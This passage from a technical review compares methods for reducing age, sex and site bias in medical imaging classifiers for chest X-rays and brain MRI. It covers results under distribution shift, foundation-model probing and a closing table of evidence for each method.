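- resampling, which gives every batch an even spread of ages
- adversarial training with gradient reversal
- "just train twice", which trains a network once and then again with more weight on the images it got wrong
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever ten-year age group has the largest error

The measure, which Brown and colleagues used for age, is the percentage change in the odds of a positive result per decade of age among people with the same diagnosis.

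| Method | MIMIC-CXR, no added shift | MIMIC-CXR, strongest shift | CheXpert, no added shift | CheXpert, strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Resampling | 30.9% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Just train twice | 24.2% | 30.3% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| GroupDRO | 21.3% | 35.9% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% |

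On MIMIC-CXR, the adversarial method lost its whole advantage over ordinary training under the strongest shift, and resampling and GroupDRO did worse than no correction. The slope penalty also got worse but still did much better than these methods. Averaged over the shifts, it lowered the AUROC by only 0.3 points on MIMIC-CXR and 0.15 on CheXpert, while training twice lowered it by 2.8 and 3.6 points.

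The poor result for resampling is consistent with the good result for rebalancing in the other benchmark. Resampling evens out the ages in each batch but doesn't change how common the disease is at each age, so age still predicts the diagnosis.

The adversarial method may have had too few examples. If the training set contains few people at one end of the age range, the confounder head can't learn to predict their age, so the encoder isn't trained to remove that information. CF-Net had a similar problem with girls in early puberty.

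The comparison favours the slope penalty in one respect, because the measure of unfairness is itself based on straight-line trends with age. A network that made most of its errors among the youngest and oldest people could have a slope near zero and still score well on fairness. Kurian and colleagues tested only chest X-rays, but the trend they correct also exists in Alzheimer's MRI. Anyone with a trained classifier could check for it by plotting difficulty against age within each diagnosis.

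### Fairness at another hospital

In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. This experiment produced the finding discussed earlier that fairness at one hospital often doesn't carry over to another. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined). The training methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two kinds of adversarial training, and averaging a network's weights during training.

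At the original hospital, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with about the same AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. For fluid around the lungs, the networks' fairness by age in the original collection had a correlation of 0.98 with their fairness in the other collections. For a collapsed lung, with fairness measured by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in the original collection tended to be less fair in the others.

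A network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared ill men and ill women equally often on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men. A test at the original hospital couldn't have revealed this difference.

Hospitals usually have to choose a network before seeing how it performs on new data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, considering only networks with a good AUROC at the original hospital. Picking the network whose representation contained the least information about the attribute worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in error rates at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training produced the smallest gaps on average.

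Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the advantage of adversarial over ordinary training. Forty-two comparisons can't produce a p-value that small, so it seems to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate evidence. The ranking is still useful, but the p-value is a poor measure of its reliability.

Differences between the two studies could explain why adversarial training did well for Yang and colleagues but not for Kurian and colleagues. Yang and colleagues averaged over several attributes and chose the fairest network from many settings, whereas Kurian and colleagues looked only at age and made the training and test ages extremely different. Adversarial training may therefore work after an ordinary change of hospital but fail when the new patients' ages are rare in the training data.

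### Careful ordinary training in neuroimaging

Brain researchers may not need special corrections. In *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) trained classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism on measurements computed from MRI scans in three large collections.

The baseline was a small neural network trained on data that had undergone little preparation. For Alzheimer's disease, it had an AUROC of 0.92 but did better for women than for men and worse for people over 80. Missing values were then filled in, skewed measurements were rescaled, and good training settings were searched for systematically. The same kind of network again had an AUROC of 0.92, but its performance no longer differed significantly by sex, age, race or study. An ensemble, which combines several kinds of model, reached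 0.94 and also showed no significant differences.

For schizophrenia, the carefully trained network's performance still differed significantly between clinical studies, while the ensemble's did not. The autism results are less informative about fairness because the network's AUROC was only 0.57, which is so close to chance that there was little room for performance to differ between groups.

The non-significant results are also weak evidence that the gap closed, because each comparison used only five held-out test sets and a strict significance threshold of 0.01. For sex in Alzheimer's disease, careful training reduced the size of the difference (Cohen's f) from 1.13 to 0.69, but researchers conventionally call anything above 0.4 large.

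More generally, the AUROC within each group can hide an age effect. If ageing raises the scores of patients and healthy people by the same amount, the classifier still ranks patients above healthy people equally well at every age. But with a single cut-off, it flags more of the old people and misses more of the young patients. Wang and colleagues also measured differences in error rates, which were smaller for the ensemble than for the baseline network.

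The test sets came from the same pooled studies as the training data, so metadata and diagnosis were probably linked in about the same way in both. Careful tuning doesn't change those links, and these results give no evidence that it would have prevented the shortcut that Achara and colleagues produced with deliberately biased data.

In *Reply to Holm et al*, a response to a letter about their findings, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) wrote that careful training reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that they don't consider such training sufficient.

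### Brain MRI foundation models

More recent work often uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on many scans, mostly without diagnoses. Other researchers then freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its representation. Researchers hope that broad training makes the representation depend less on the peculiarities of one dataset.

Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A4-MR*, compared their model with several others on ADNI scans. Their model separated Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with an AUROC of 87.0% for women and 89.2% for men, and between 88.8% and 89.9% in all three age groups. None of these differences was significant.

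With one cut-off for everyone, however, every model flagged older people more often. For the model by Dsouza and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 57% in people under 70 to 83% in older people, and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rose from 0% to 17%. The equal AUROCs did not show this difference. The difference may not come from a shortcut, since ordinary ageing makes a healthy brain look more like a patient's. Either way, a clinic using a single cut-off would miss a larger share of its younger patients than of its older ones. Dsouza and colleagues recommend adjusting the results for age and scanning protocol.

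Dsouza and colleagues' model showed no such shift by sex, but BrainIAC's detection rate for the disease was 29.5 percentage points higher in male patients than in female patients. Dsouza and colleagues also trained classifiers on only women and only men. With their own model, both classifiers worked about equally well for either sex, but worse than one trained on everyone. This fits Petersen and colleagues' earlier finding that the sex ratio alone has little effect.

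The scanner may affect performance more than the patient's sex or race does. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar AUROCs across age, sex and race groups for several brain conditions, and the main differences are between scanner manufacturers. These AUROCs are again calculated within groups, so they don't rule out the cut-off problem.

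Foundation models also don't discard age and sex. *BrainG3N* (2026) trained linear probes on several frozen models using 35,309 scans. Probes on BrainIAC predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.79 and age with an average error of 7.3 years, compared with 0.97 and 4.4 years for the newer BrainG3N model. A representation that describes anatomy better gives a diagnostic classifier more information about age and sex that it could use as a shortcut.

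Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, warns that a successful probe doesn't show that training put the information in the model. On scans from six sites, a probe for site scored 0.95 on a trained model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.96 on an untrained copy of the same network. The raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, gave 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. Rahbar recommends running every probe on an untrained network and on the raw image as well.

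Removing information about a scan's source from a frozen representation may not help either. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested eight frozen representations on 17 brain MRI datasets. The main task was to recognise the type of MRI scan, such as T1 or T2, in a dataset that the classifier hadn't been trained on. Most representations failed, although the same task was easy within each dataset.

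Luu and Tuchinov then tried to remove the information about the dataset in four ways, including adversarial training. None improved performance on new datasets. They attribute this to each dataset encoding the same content along different directions. Suppose men's and women's scans differ mainly in the first number of the representation in one dataset, and mainly in the second number in another. A classifier trained on the first dataset will fail on the other, even after each dataset's average is subtracted. They found that this mismatch also explains which datasets classifiers fail on when predicting sex. They tested the removal methods only on scan type, so the result may not extend to diagnosis.

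Two studies of African patients found that foundation models had limited benefits for diagnosis. In *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.86 at best on a Nigerian dementia dataset, a small gain over a network trained from scratch. Differences between African and other cohorts seemed to depend more on dataset size than on origin. In *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026), most of the four frozen models did no better than a network trained from scratch at distinguishing dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy controls. Many of those scans came from weaker scanners than those used for the big research datasets.

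For chest X-rays, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than those in radiologists' readings. There still seems to be no study that corrects a brain MRI foundation model for age or sex and then checks its diagnoses in a new cohort.

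### The evidence for each method

Two smaller studies extend the evidence on distance correlation. *Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks* used it to make features from functional MRI less dependent on the scanner, and found that larger batches made training more stable. *DISCO* (2025) used a conditional version of distance correlation. One of its experiments involved several biases at once, but used synthetic images.

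In the table, "shift" covers inverted test sets, test sets with different ages, and data from other places. No method seems to have passed all four kinds of test on the same diagnostic brain dataset.

| Method | Brain scans | Shift | Fresh probe | Several confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ordinary training | Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, autism | None known | None known | Checked one at a time |
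| Rebalancing | Age group in healthy cohorts | Good on inverted brain slices, X-rays and eye scans | Sex readable from X-rays, near chance in brain slices | Two at once |
| Residualisation | Alzheimer's disease | Mixed results in a second cohort, predicting sex | A nonlinear probe recovered sex and race from X-rays | Yes, with a risk of leakage |
| Regression layers | Alzheimer's disease | None known | None known, only distance correlation | Age and sex |
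| Altered scans (CounterSynth) | White-matter damage | Good for age groups rare in training | None known | None known |
| Adversarial training | HIV, Alzheimer's disease | Good across hospitals on X-rays, poor under a strong age shift | Little age left in HIV controls, sex readable from X-rays | Eleven at once, without a fresh probe |
| Split with distance correlation | Age group in healthy cohorts | Good on X-rays only with rebalancing | Near chance only with rebalancing | Poor with two on brain slices |
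| Split with mutual information | Age group and sex in healthy cohorts | Good on inverted sets | Near chance | Two on brain slices, using MIMM-X |
| MedIDL | Mild impairment, Parkinson's disease and others | None known | None known | Age, sex and site |
| Slope penalty | None known | Best under age shift on X-rays | None known | Age only |
| Removing the dataset signal from a frozen model | Type of MRI scan | No gain on new datasets | Used to check the removal | Dataset and scan properties |
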